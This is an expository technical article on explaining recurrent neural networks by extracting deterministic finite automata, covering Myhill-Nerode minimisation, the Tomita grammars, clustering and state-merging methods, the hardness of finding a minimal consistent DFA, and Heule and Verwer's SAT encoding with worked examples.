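# Learning minimal finite automata from labelled words to explain recurrent neural networks

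## Recurrent networks, finite automata and what extraction means

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each symbol to the next. After training on labelled examples, it can classify sequences by whether they belong to some set, such as the set of well-formed email addresses. The rule it has learned is encoded in its weights, often many thousands of them, and nobody can read it from them directly. Automaton extraction is the attempt to rewrite this rule as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with a finite number of states, connected by arrows, that a person can draw on a page. Researchers have worked on this since around 1990, using tools from automata theory and from grammatical inference, the study of how to learn formal languages from example strings.

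### Words and automata

Let Σ be a finite alphabet, such as {0, 1}. A word is a finite sequence of symbols from Σ, including the empty word ε. A language is any set of words.

A DFA is a tuple ⟨Σ, Q, i, F, δ⟩, where Σ is the alphabet, Q is a finite set of states, i is the initial state, F is the set of accepting states, and the transition function δ gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. A run on a word starts in i and follows δ symbol by symbol. The DFA accepts the word if the run ends in F and rejects it otherwise. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its words.

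Every finite language is regular, because a DFA with one state per prefix can recognize it. So no finite set of tests can prove that a network's language is not regular, though fitting the tests may require a large, unwieldy DFA.

### The network as a state machine

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, define an RNN acceptor by an initial hidden state h₀ (a vector of d real numbers), an update function g, and a classifier f that maps a hidden state to accept or reject. On the word x₁x₂…xₙ the network computes

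h₁ = g(h₀, x₁), h₂ = g(h₁, x₂), …, hₙ = g(hₙ₋₁, xₙ)

and its answer is f(hₙ). In the simplest common design, the Elman network, g(h, x) = tanh(Wx + Uh + b), where x is a vector with a 1 in the position of the current symbol and 0 everywhere else, and training sets W, U and b. Later designs such as the LSTM and the GRU have a more elaborate g, but the definition stays the same.

Put this next to the tuple above and the match is plain: h₀ corresponds to i, g to δ, and f to F. The same hidden state and the same symbol always give the same next hidden state. An RNN acceptor is therefore already a deterministic automaton. The trouble is that its states are real vectors, and there may be infinitely many of them. (A computer stores the numbers to finite precision, so strictly speaking the set is finite. But 100 numbers of 32 bits each allow 2³²⁰⁰ combinations, and nobody is going to draw that.)

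Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, build an automaton directly from the network's hidden vectors. Each vector the network reaches after reading a word becomes a state, labelled with the network's output, and an arrow joins two states wherever a symbol leads from one vector to the other. Two words that lead to exactly the same vector share a state, since the network's later behaviour depends only on that vector and the symbols that follow. If every word leads to a different vector, the result is an infinite tree with one state per word, which is correct but useless as a description of the network.

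### How few states would do

The smallest number of states a DFA for a language L can have depends only on L, and the Myhill-Nerode theorem gives this number. A suffix w separates two words u and v if exactly one of uw and vw is in L. If no suffix separates them, u and v are equivalent. This relation divides all words into classes. The theorem states that L is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite, and that the smallest DFA for L then has one state per class.

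To prove this, suppose a DFA for L reaches the same state after two prefixes from different classes. Some suffix separates the prefixes, but from a shared state that suffix leads to a single final state, so the DFA accepts both words or rejects both, although only one is in L. Different classes therefore need different states. The classes themselves can serve as the states of a DFA that starts in the class of ε, moves from the class of u to the class of ua on the symbol a, and accepts in the classes whose members belong to L. The choice of u within its class does not matter, because equivalent prefixes stay equivalent after the same symbol. This DFA accepts exactly L. Any other DFA for L of the same size must also have one state per class, with the same transitions, so it differs only in the names of its states. This is why we can speak of *the* minimal DFA of a language. A larger DFA can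 be reduced to it by dropping the states that no word reaches and merging the states that no suffix separates.

Take the words over {0, 1} with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Only the two parities matter for the future, which gives four classes:

| State | Shortest prefix | Number of 0s | Number of 1s | After 0 | After 1 | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | ε | even | even | B | C | yes |
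| B | 0 | odd | even | A | D | no |
| C | 1 | even | odd | D | A | no |
| D | 01 | odd | odd | C | B | no |

The empty suffix separates A from the rest. The suffix 0 separates B from C and D, because 00 is in the language while 10 and 010 are not. The suffix 1 separates C from D, because 11 is in the language and 011 is not. All four states are therefore distinct, so no three-state DFA can recognise the language.

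A network trained on this language need not use only four hidden vectors, though. It may reach one vector after 00 and a quite different one after 11 and still label every word correctly, as long as the difference never affects a label, whatever input follows. Words that lead to the same vector are equivalent, but the converse need not hold, so extraction has to group many vectors or prefixes into the few classes of the network's language.

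Sometimes training does part of the grouping. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 100 hidden units on parity, a task related to the example, in which the output is whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Its minimal DFA has two states. The training data were all sequences of up to ten symbols. They extracted an automaton at each epoch (one pass through the data), and it first grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data. Then, just as the training loss reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite. At that point the network also became correct on much longer sequences, up to the 10,000 symbols tested. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged gave the same outputs for every possible continuation, which is the Myhill-Nerode condition. But hidden states for short prefixes could stay separate even when they were equivalent, so the finite automaton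 could still have redundant states.

### What a surrogate is for

An extracted DFA is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network and is used to explain or check it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields where a model may need validation before use. A person can read a five-state diagram, and a program can compare it with a specification. Some of the networks that Weiss and colleagues studied had 100% accuracy on both training and test data, yet the DFAs extracted from them were large and tangled, although the intended language had a small one. This mismatch led Weiss and colleagues to words that the networks misclassified.

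The natural measure of a surrogate is fidelity, which is the share of words from a stated distribution on which the surrogate and the network agree. Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is agreement with the language the network was supposed to learn. A faithful surrogate of a bad network should make the same mistakes as the network.

Black-box extraction uses only the network's outputs, so it applies to anything that labels words, recurrent or not. For example, Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, feed words to a model and record the numbers it returns, without access to a dataset or to the model's inner representation. White-box extraction also reads the hidden states. These provide more information because two nearby hidden vectors suggest that two prefixes lead to the same automaton state, whereas outputs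 can only reveal differences between prefixes one suffix at a time.

### The Tomita grammars

An extraction method is easier to judge when the correct automaton is known in advance. Most researchers use seven small regular languages that Tomita proposed in 1982 in *Dynamic Construction Of Finite Automata From Examples Using Hill-Climbing*, a paper on learning automata by local search. The state counts below include the rejecting state that no word can leave, if there is one.

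| Grammar | Accepted words over {0, 1} | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | every odd run of 1s is followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 5 |

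These toy grammars vary in difficulty. Grammars 1, 2 and 7 accept very few of the words of any given length, as Wang and colleagues point out, while 5 and 6 are much closer to an even split between accepted and rejected words. In grammar 5, the example above, changing any one symbol of an accepted word turns it into a rejected one. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the benchmark to compare a new algorithm with older ones.

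### The older route: clusters of hidden states

The first extraction methods were white-box, and they are now mostly out of use as ways of explaining a network. They build on an observation from *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, in which Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained an Elman network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in 60,000 strings from a small finite-state grammar. Tested on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical, the network accepted all the grammatical ones and rejected all the others. A cluster analysis of its hidden vectors grouped them by the node of the grammar that the string had reached.

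The clusters in the same paper do not correspond exactly to DFA states, because the vectors within each cluster split further according to the path that led to the node, which a DFA state by definition does not record. Clear clusters also appeared only when hidden units were scarce. With more units than the task needed, a network could perform just as well without vectors that clearly distinguished the nodes.

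Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned the observation into a procedure in the early 1990s. They cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, treated each resulting cell as a state, recorded which symbol leads from which cell to which, and minimised the result. To test this, they had a program generate a random ten-state DFA, which they did not look at, and trained four networks on 1,000 labelled strings. Three converged. The same ten-state DFA came out of one network at q = 2 and out of another at q = 2, 3 and 4, while the other settings gave DFAs that were all different and usually had over 100 states. They chose the small DFA that kept recurring, and it matched the one the program had generated. It was also more accurate than the networks, each of which mislabelled some of the 65,535 strings of up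 to 15 symbols, usually under 1%. That helps anyone who wants to recover the grammar, but it also means that the DFA does not fully describe what the network does, because it leaves out the network's mistakes.

Later work usually cites the version in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996). The search begins at h₀ and marks its cell as the initial state. For each symbol, it computes the next hidden vector and adds a transition to the cell containing that vector. It continues from there only if the cell is new. Each cell accepts or rejects according to the first vector that reached it. Because there are finitely many cells, the search always ends and produces a DFA, though not necessarily a good one.

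A weakness of this method is how many cells it can create. Each cell combines one of q intervals from each of d dimensions, so there are qᵈ cells. At q = 3, two hidden units give 9 cells, eight units (the size of the network in the original demonstration) give 6,561, and a hundred give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The search reaches only a fraction of these, but that can still be far too many. If q is too small, however, two vectors that the network treats differently share a cell, and the first one reached determines where the cell's arrows go. *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2021) gives a two-dimensional example where this happens at q = 3. The grid then has to become finer everywhere, even where it was already fine enough.

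Clustering places the boundaries according to where the hidden vectors lie. The k-means algorithm divides a sample of these vectors into K groups around K centres, so the user chooses the number of states directly and it no longer depends on the dimension. Kolen raised an objection in 1994 that applies to both grids and clusters. A recurrent network can drive nearby vectors apart exponentially fast, so vectors in the same group may lead to different outcomes on the same later input, and the extracted machine may look nondeterministic even though the network is deterministic.

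Wang and colleagues tested this experimentally. For each Tomita grammar, they trained ten networks from random initial hidden states on words of 3 to 15 symbols. They clustered the hidden vectors with every K from 3 to 15, kept the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol, and minimised the result, which gave 130 extractions per grammar. On average, 75% of these produced a DFA with no errors on the test words, ranging from 100% for grammar 1 to 50% for grammar 3. Some failures were unavoidable, because grammars 3 and 7 need five states and so cannot be extracted with K below 5. When K was large enough, the random initial hidden state had little effect, which is decent evidence against Kolen's worry, at least for languages this small.

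Larger networks were easier to extract from. On grammar 3, networks with five hidden units never gave a correct DFA, while those with more than twenty usually did. This seems to conflict with the 1989 finding that spare units blur the clusters. A likely explanation is that when spare units split one state into several clusters according to the path that led to it, minimisation, the last step, merges them again, so a large K does no harm.

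In these experiments, "correct" means correct about the grammar, and a DFA's accuracy can differ greatly from its fidelity to the network. After ten epochs on grammar 3, one network classified 99% of the short test words correctly, but only 9% of words with 200 symbols. The DFA extracted from it classified all of the long words correctly. Since there are only two possible labels, the DFA agreed with the network on only 9% of those words.

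Weiss and colleagues also criticize both grids and clusters for fixing the partition before extraction starts, with no way to detect that it is too coarse. In practice, people ran the extraction with several settings and kept whichever DFA scored best. Later methods that query the network avoid some of that guesswork.

Clustering is still used when the goal is to build a good automaton rather than to explain a network. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) use k-means on hidden states to build transducers, automata that rewrite one string into another, for tasks such as inflecting verbs. They found that ordinary accept-or-reject training did not produce well-separated hidden states on real linguistic data, so they trained the network to predict an output at every symbol and added a penalty that discourages the update function from pushing nearby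 hidden states apart.

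## The smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled words

Methods based on grids and clusters start from the network's hidden vectors. Another approach uses only labels. It runs the network on some words, records which ones the network accepts and rejects, and looks for the smallest DFA that gives those words the same labels. The search does not depend on where the labels come from, and much of its theory dates from the 1970s.

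A sample consists of two finite sets with no word in common, the positive words S⁺ and the negative words S⁻. A DFA is consistent with the sample if it accepts every word in S⁺ and rejects every word in S⁻. A minimal consistent DFA is a consistent DFA with as few states as possible. *DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) calls it a "minimal separating DFA" because its language separates S⁺ from S⁻.

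Finding the smallest DFA that fits a sample is different from finding the minimal DFA of a language. A language labels every word, its minimal DFA is unique, and a program can compute that DFA quickly from any larger one for the same language. When a sample labels only a few words, a consistent DFA may accept or reject any of the others. In *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, Pitt and Warmuth warn against building a DFA that accepts exactly the positive words and then minimising it. The result is consistent with the sample, but there may be a much smaller consistent DFA that also accepts words outside the sample.

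### Five words, worked by hand

Heule and Verwer's *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers* uses a sample small enough to solve by hand. The alphabet is {a, b}, the positive words are a, abaa and bb, and the negative words are b and abb.

Any consistent DFA must reach three different states after the prefixes ε, a and b. The suffix bb separates ε from a, because bb is positive and abb is negative. The suffix b separates ε from b, because b is negative and bb is positive. The empty suffix separates a from b, because a is positive and b is negative. This is the Myhill-Nerode argument again, except that a suffix can separate two prefixes only if both resulting words have labels in the sample.

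Call the three states E, A and B, after the prefixes ε, a and b. Then E leads to A on a and to B on b, A accepts, and B rejects. The remaining arrows follow from the other three words:

- The arrow from A on b must go to E. If it went back to A, the DFA would accept abb. If it went to B, then abb and bb would end in the same state, although they have opposite labels.
- The word abaa now runs through A, E and A, and its last symbol follows the arrow from A on a. That arrow must therefore lead to an accepting state.
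- The arrow from B on b must also lead to an accepting state, because bb is positive.
- No word in the sample uses the arrow from B on a, so it can go anywhere.

Three states are therefore enough. If E accepts, the arrow from A on a and the arrow from B on b each have two possible targets, and the arrow from B on a has three, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 automata. If E rejects, A is the only accepting state and only the arrow from B on a leaves a choice, which gives 3 more. The sample therefore has fifteen minimal consistent DFAs. They accept fifteen different languages, because in each DFA every state is reachable and the sample separates all three states. The shortcut that uses only the positive words would have given seven states.

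The fifteen automata give the same answer on some words outside the sample. All of them accept aa, for instance, because aa ends in the same state as abaa. They differ on other words. Only twelve accept ε, and only nine accept ba. Someone who runs a program on this sample and gets one three-state diagram can't tell from the diagram which of its answers the sample forced.

### Why prefer the smallest?

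Heule and Verwer appeal to Occam's razor. By this argument, some DFA produced the labels, and the simplest DFA that fits them is the best explanation. A DFA with fewer states is simpler, so the smallest consistent DFA gives the language that most likely produced the sample.

The argument assumes that some DFA produced the labels, which may be false of a neural network. The number of states a language needs, and so how simple it seems, also depends on the kind of automaton. A DFA needs 1,024 states to recognize the words over {0, 1} whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, but a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several arrows for the same symbol leaving a state, needs only eleven. The conclusion about likelihood follows only if small DFAs are more common sources of labels, which nobody has shown. In the example, size does not distinguish the fifteen candidates. The smallest DFA that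 fits a sample can also be smaller than the true one. Tomita's grammar 5 needs four states, but two are enough to fit its labels for ε (positive), 0 and 1 (both negative).

A better argument does not need Occam's razor. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant restate a 1987 theorem of Blumer and colleagues, roughly that a learner will predict well if it always finds a consistent hypothesis much shorter than the sample. For DFAs, a counting argument shows why. With N states and two symbols, there are N²ᴺ ways to choose the transitions and 2ᴺ ways to choose the accepting states, which gives 312.5 million automata for N = 5. A DFA that mislabels more than 1% of words, under whatever distribution supplies them, fits m random words with probability below 0.99ᵐ. With 2,300 words, the chance that even one such five-state DFA fits them all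 is at most 312.5 million × 0.99²³⁰⁰, which is under 3%. So if the target has at most five states, the smallest consistent DFA is very probably right on at least 99% of further words.

The calculation would hold equally well for any list of 312.5 million automata, whatever their size, as long as someone fixed the list before drawing the words and the list included the target. Small automata help only because there are few of them. The guarantee covers only new words from the same distribution as the sample, so a sample of short words gives no assurance about long ones.

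A network's occasional mistakes usually take extra states to describe, so the smallest DFA will leave them out if the sample misses them, much as Giles and colleagues' ten-state DFA did. A consistent DFA does have to reproduce every mistake in the sample.

### Samples that determine the target

Adding words to a sample can remove the ambiguity. Suppose that the five-word sample also has ε as a negative word. Three of the fifteen automata remain, and they differ only in where B goes on a. If ba is positive, that arrow must lead to A, and a single DFA is left:

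| State | After a | After b | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (initial) | A | B | no |
| A | A | E | yes |
| B | A | A | no |

These seven words form a characteristic sample, a finite set of labelled words that determines the target. Adding more correctly labelled words leaves this DFA as the only smallest one that fits. Every regular language has such a sample. If its minimal DFA has N states, then any other language with a DFA of at most N states differs from it on some word of at most 2N − 2 symbols, so all words up to that length, with their labels, form a characteristic sample. With two symbols, that is 511 words for five states and about 550 billion for twenty, although a well-chosen sample can be far smaller.

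Whether a sample determines the target depends on the learning algorithm. The seven words are enough for a program that finds the smallest consistent DFA. Faster algorithms need more informative samples, and the literature usually defines a characteristic sample relative to one such algorithm. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) contrasts this with conditions on the shape of the sample that do not refer to the target. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin showed in 1973 that if the sample labels all words up to some length, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest consistent DFA. Angluin proved in 1978 that the problem becomes hard again when even a small fraction of those words is missing.

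### How hard the search is

Finding the smallest consistent DFA is hard in the sense that the following decision problem is NP-complete: given a sample and a number k, is some DFA with at most k states consistent with the sample? The problem is in NP because a proposed DFA is easy to check by running it on the words. NP-completeness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, including the satisfiability of Boolean formulas. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, or equivalently that P ≠ NP.

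Finding the smallest DFA that fits a sample is at least as hard as finding the fewest colours needed to colour a graph, a classic NP-hard problem. Zhang published a reduction in 2020, reviewed by Dumitru and colleagues, that shows this. It uses each vertex and each edge of the graph as a symbol. The empty word ε is positive, and every word that consists of one vertex is negative. For each edge e between vertices u and v, ue is positive and ve is negative, so u and v must lead to different states, just as they must have different colours in a colouring of the graph. A DFA with K + 1 states fits the sample exactly when K colours are enough for the graph.

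The standard reference for NP-completeness is a 1978 paper by Gold. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, pointed out that Gold's proof concerns Mealy machines, which put their outputs on transitions and can be smaller than DFAs for the same language. Two later adaptations to DFAs over two symbols contained errors. In one, a DFA of the required size existed even though the formula had no solution. Lingg and colleagues supplied a correct proof, so the theorem is true.

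Finding a DFA close to the smallest size is also hard in the worst case. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA with fewer than optᵏ states for any constant k, where opt is the number of states in the smallest one. This holds even for two symbols, and even if the algorithm may return a nondeterministic automaton or a regular expression instead. Dumitru and colleagues cite a sharper 2014 result by Chalermsook and colleagues, which shows that guaranteeing a DFA within a factor of n^(1−c) of the optimum is NP-hard for every constant c > 0, where n is the size of the sample. A DFA with one state per prefix of the sample's words hardly generalises, but it is already within a factor of order n of the optimum, so if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee a much smaller DFA on the worst samples.

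A recurrent network can label every prefix of a word as it reads it, but this extra information does not in general make the problem easier. Dumitru and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-complete even when the sample consists of all the prefixes of a single binary string.

A learner might still predict the labels well without producing a small automaton, but Kearns and Valiant largely ruled this out in 1994. They showed that if a polynomial-time algorithm could learn DFAs from random labelled words, under every distribution, even slightly better than guessing, it could also invert the RSA encryption function and factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4). This holds whatever form the algorithm's hypothesis takes, so the limit also applies to neural networks. The proof relies on the fact that an eavesdropper who knows a public key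 can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each one gives her a labelled example of decryption. If she could learn from such examples, she could read other people's messages. Kearns and Valiant turn decryption, step by step, into a task that a DFA of polynomial size can perform. They also note that the limit doesn't apply to a learner who can choose words and ask for their labels, which anyone who can run the network is able to do.

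The theorems of Gold, of Pitt and Warmuth, and of Kearns and Valiant still hold at the end of 2026. P versus NP remains open, as Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) notes, and none of these theorems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. That hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP. It states that 3-SAT (satisfiability for formulas whose clauses have three variables each) takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n log log n / √(log n), as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by a Claude model. Any proof that relied on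 the hypothesis to show that finding a minimal consistent DFA must take a certain exponential time no longer establishes that bound.

OpenAI's algorithm will not help anyone find automata faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind today's practical SAT solvers.

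A computer can try all 312.5 million automata with five states and two symbols, but not the roughly 10²³ with ten states. The samples people meet in practice may still be much easier than the ones in worst-case proofs, and an exact search can exploit this by translating the problem into a Boolean formula for a SAT solver. The older approach is to use a heuristic that doesn't guarantee a smallest DFA.

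### State merging

State merging starts from the prefix tree, the tree-shaped automaton with one state for each prefix of the sample's words. For the five-word sample it has eight states: ε, a, b, ab, bb, aba, abb and abaa. All but ε, ab and aba have a label. The tree fits the sample perfectly but cannot label any word that isn't a prefix of a sample word. The tree can also be very large. For one family of samples with five symbols and words of length 10, Dell'Erba and colleagues counted 3,369,694 states.

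To generalise, the algorithm joins states of the tree. RPNI, which Oncina and García published in 1992, does so in a fixed order. Soubki and Heinz (2023), in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, describe it with colours, where red states will be part of the final automaton and blue states are candidates for merging:

1. Colour the root red and its children blue.
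2. Take the blue state closest to the root and try to merge it with a red state. If the merged state has two arrows with the same symbol, merge their targets as well, and continue until the automaton is deterministic again.
3. If this would join an accepting state to a rejecting one, undo the merge and try the next red state.
4. If no red state works, colour the blue state red and its uncoloured children blue. Repeat from step 2 until every state is red.

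On the five words, a cannot merge with ε, because that would also merge bb with abb, and b cannot merge with ε, because that would also merge b with bb. Both merges would join words with opposite labels. Since a and b also have opposite labels, they cannot merge with each other, so ε, a and b are all red. Next, ab merges with ε, which also merges aba with a and abb with b, without conflict. The last two states, bb and abaa, can both merge with ε, so ε becomes accepting. Adding the missing arrow from B on a then gives one of the fifteen minimal DFAs.

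ε accepts here only because of the order in which RPNI tries merges, since it performs the first one that does not fail. Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) instead scores each possible merge by how many label checks it passes and performs the one with the highest score. Merging bb with ε checks no labels, since ε has none, but merging bb with a combines two accepting states. EDSM therefore merges bb into A, later does the same with abaa, and leaves ε without a label. Given the same five words, the two heuristics produce different automata, both of the smallest possible size.

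RPNI runs in polynomial time and is guaranteed to return the minimal DFA of the target if the sample contains a characteristic sample for RPNI. This condition is stronger than the one for exact search. From the seven words above, RPNI recovers the three-state target. If aab is added with its correct label, negative, RPNI considers aa early, finds no conflict with ε and merges the two. This merge is wrong, and because RPNI never undoes a merge, it ends with four states and rejects aa, which the target accepts. The smallest consistent DFA is unchanged by the added word. RPNI would avoid the mistake only if the sample contained a word that separates aa from ε, such as aa itself with a positive label.

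EDSM has no comparable theorem to support it, but it tied for first place in Abbadingo, a 1997 competition in learning DFAs from sparse samples. Heule and Verwer report that it could learn a DFA with 500 states to about 99% accuracy from 60,000 strings.

The results of a more recent test were worse. Soubki and Heinz ran RPNI, EDSM and a third algorithm, ALERGIA, on 1,140 regular languages from a benchmark called MLRegTest. Half of the test words are positive, so guessing scores 50%. EDSM did best overall, but the three algorithms averaged only 58.5% with 1,000 training words and 65.5% with 100,000. When each positive test word was paired with a negative one that differed by a single edit, the average fell to about 54%. Neural networks had done better on the same benchmark.

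The likely cause is that every training word had at least 20 symbols. The most important decisions in state merging come near the root of the prefix tree, where a sample of long words has few labels. Soubki and Heinz added fewer than 1,000 shorter words to each training set, and the accuracy of RPNI and EDSM rose by nearly 15 percentage points. A shortage of short words may be unavoidable in a fixed dataset, but a trained network can label short words as easily as long ones.

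## Finding the smallest automaton with a SAT solver

State merging is fast, but it doesn't show whether a smaller automaton would also fit the sample. Finding out requires a search through all the smaller automata, usually with a SAT solver, a program that takes a Boolean formula and either returns values that make it true or reports that none exist. Heule and Verwer constructed a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some DFA with k states fits the sample. Their program increases k until the solver finds values that make the formula true.

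### Colouring the prefix tree

Suppose that a DFA with k states fits the sample, and number its states from 1 to k. Each node of the prefix tree stands for a prefix, and the DFA is in some state after reading it. Paint the node with that state's number. The tree now has a colouring with k colours that obeys two rules:

- A positive node and a negative node never have the same colour.
- If two nodes have the same colour, so do their children on the same symbol.

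Conversely, any colouring that obeys both rules gives a DFA that fits the sample. The colours are its states, and its arrows come from the tree. Arrows that no sample word uses can go anywhere. So looking for a DFA with k states is the same as looking for a colouring with k colours.

Coste and Nicolas proposed this view in 1997. In ordinary graph colouring, every constraint is an edge between two nodes that must have different colours. The second rule is conditional, so Coste and Nicolas had to change the graph and solve it again each time the rule applied. A Boolean formula can include the condition directly.

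The two rules together can produce conflicts that neither produces alone. In the five-word sample (positive a, abaa and bb; negative b and abb), the nodes a and ab conflict even though no suffix separates them directly. If they had the same colour, the second rule would require their children on b, ab and abb, to have the same colour too. Then a, ab and abb would all have one colour, although a is positive and abb is negative. The five-word tree has ten conflicting pairs. Six join nodes with opposite labels, and the other four follow from the second rule.

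### Variables and clauses

Heule and Verwer use three kinds of Boolean variable:

- x(v,i) is true if node v has colour i.
- y(a,i,j) is true if the arrow from state i on the symbol a goes to state j.
- z(i) is true if state i accepts.

The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or negated variables with "or" (∨). The solver must find values for the variables that make every clause true. A clause of the form ¬A ∨ B means "if A, then B". Four families of clauses are enough, and the last column gives the number of clauses in each for the five words at k = 3.

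| Clauses | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| x(v,1) ∨ … ∨ x(v,k), for each node v | Every node has at least one colour | 8 |
| ¬x(v,i) ∨ z(i) for positive v; ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬z(i) for negative v | Positive nodes have accepting colours, negative nodes rejecting ones | 15 |
| ¬x(u,i) ∨ ¬x(v,j) ∨ y(a,i,j), where a leads from u to v | If a parent has colour i and its child on a has colour j, then state i goes to state j on a | 63 |
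| ¬y(a,i,h) ∨ ¬y(a,i,j), for h < j | A state has at most one arrow for each symbol | 18 |

The tree has eight nodes, of which five are labelled and seven have a parent. With three colours, the encoding has 1 clause for each node, 3 for each labelled node, 9 for each parent and child, and 3 for each pair of state and symbol, which makes 8 + 15 + 63 + 18 = 104 clauses. It has 8 × 3 = 24 variables of type x, 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 of type y and 3 of type z, which makes 45.

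Only the x variables are strictly necessary. Without y, though, the second rule needs clauses for every pair of nodes that the same symbol leads to. For such a pair v and w, with parents u and t, and for all colours i and j, the formula would have to contain

¬x(u,i) ∨ ¬x(t,i) ∨ ¬x(v,j) ∨ x(w,j)

and a second clause with v and w exchanged. With |V| nodes, this gives on the order of k²|V|² clauses. The y variables act as a shared transition table. The formula compares each node with the table once, instead of with every other node, so the number drops to the order of k²|V|. For the five words the saving is small, from 162 clauses to 81. For a tree with 1,000 nodes, two symbols and ten states, it is the difference between about 50 million clauses and about 100,000. The z variables do the same for the labels. They replace one clause for each colour and each pair of opposite labels with one for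 each colour and each labelled node.

### Two colours fail and three succeed

At k = 2 the formula for the five words has 26 variables and 50 clauses. It must be unsatisfiable, since the sample separates ε, a and b. The contradiction follows from the clauses. The nodes a and b have opposite labels, so they need different colours. Suppose a has colour 1, which accepts, and b has colour 2, which rejects. The root ε must have colour 1 or colour 2.

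If ε has colour 1, the arrow from state 1 on b must go to state 2, because ε's child b has colour 2. Since a also has colour 1, its child ab must then have colour 2. So b and ab have the same colour, and their children bb and abb must too, but bb is positive and abb is negative. If ε has colour 2, the arrow from state 2 on b must lead back to state 2. Then bb, the child of b, also has colour 2, which rejects, although bb is positive. Swapping the names of the two colours changes nothing, so no colouring with two colours works.

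At k = 3 the solver might return this colouring:

| Node | ε | a | b | ab | bb | aba | abb | abaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The y and z variables define the DFA. State 1 goes to 2 on a and to 3 on b. State 2 goes to itself on a and to 1 on b. State 3 goes to 2 on b. State 2 accepts and state 3 rejects. No clause so far determines whether state 1 accepts or where state 3 goes on a, so the solver picks both. If it makes state 1 reject and sends state 3 to 2 on a, the result is the DFA that the seven-word sample determined, which is one of fifteen three-state DFAs that fit the five-word sample.

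If the formula is satisfiable at k and unsatisfiable at k − 1, then k is the minimum number of states. The satisfying assignment at k gives a DFA with k states, which you can check by running it on the sample. Unsatisfiability at k − 1 rules out every DFA with k − 1 states, and every smaller one too, because adding unreachable states would bring a smaller DFA up to k − 1. You have to trust the solver for this second result, although many current solvers can also write out a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

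### Avoiding the same search k! times

Renaming the colours in a valid colouring gives another valid colouring. If no valid colouring exists, a naive solver has to rule out every renamed version of each candidate separately. For ten states, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign the names. Symmetry breaking adds constraints that leave only some of these renamings.

Heule and Verwer use a clique, a set of nodes in which every two conflict. These nodes all need different colours, so the program can fix their colours before the search starts. The size of the clique is also a lower bound on k, so the program starts with that value. In the five-word tree, ε, a and b form a clique, so the search starts at k = 3 and a single run is enough.

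Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so the program uses a greedy method. It starts with the node that has the most conflicts, then repeatedly adds the node with the most conflicts among those that conflict with every node already chosen. For large trees, Heule and Verwer prefer to build one clique from the positive nodes and another from the negative nodes and join them, which works because every positive node conflicts with every negative one. This often gave them a larger clique. On the five words it gives a smaller one, with only two nodes, because no two positive nodes conflict and neither do the two negative nodes.

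If the clique has c nodes, (k − c)! renamings remain. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, removed the rest with clauses that force the solver to number the states in breadth-first order. The initial state is number 1. The search goes through the states in numerical order, follows the arrows of each in alphabetical order, and gives every new state the next free number. A DFA whose states are all reachable has exactly one such numbering.

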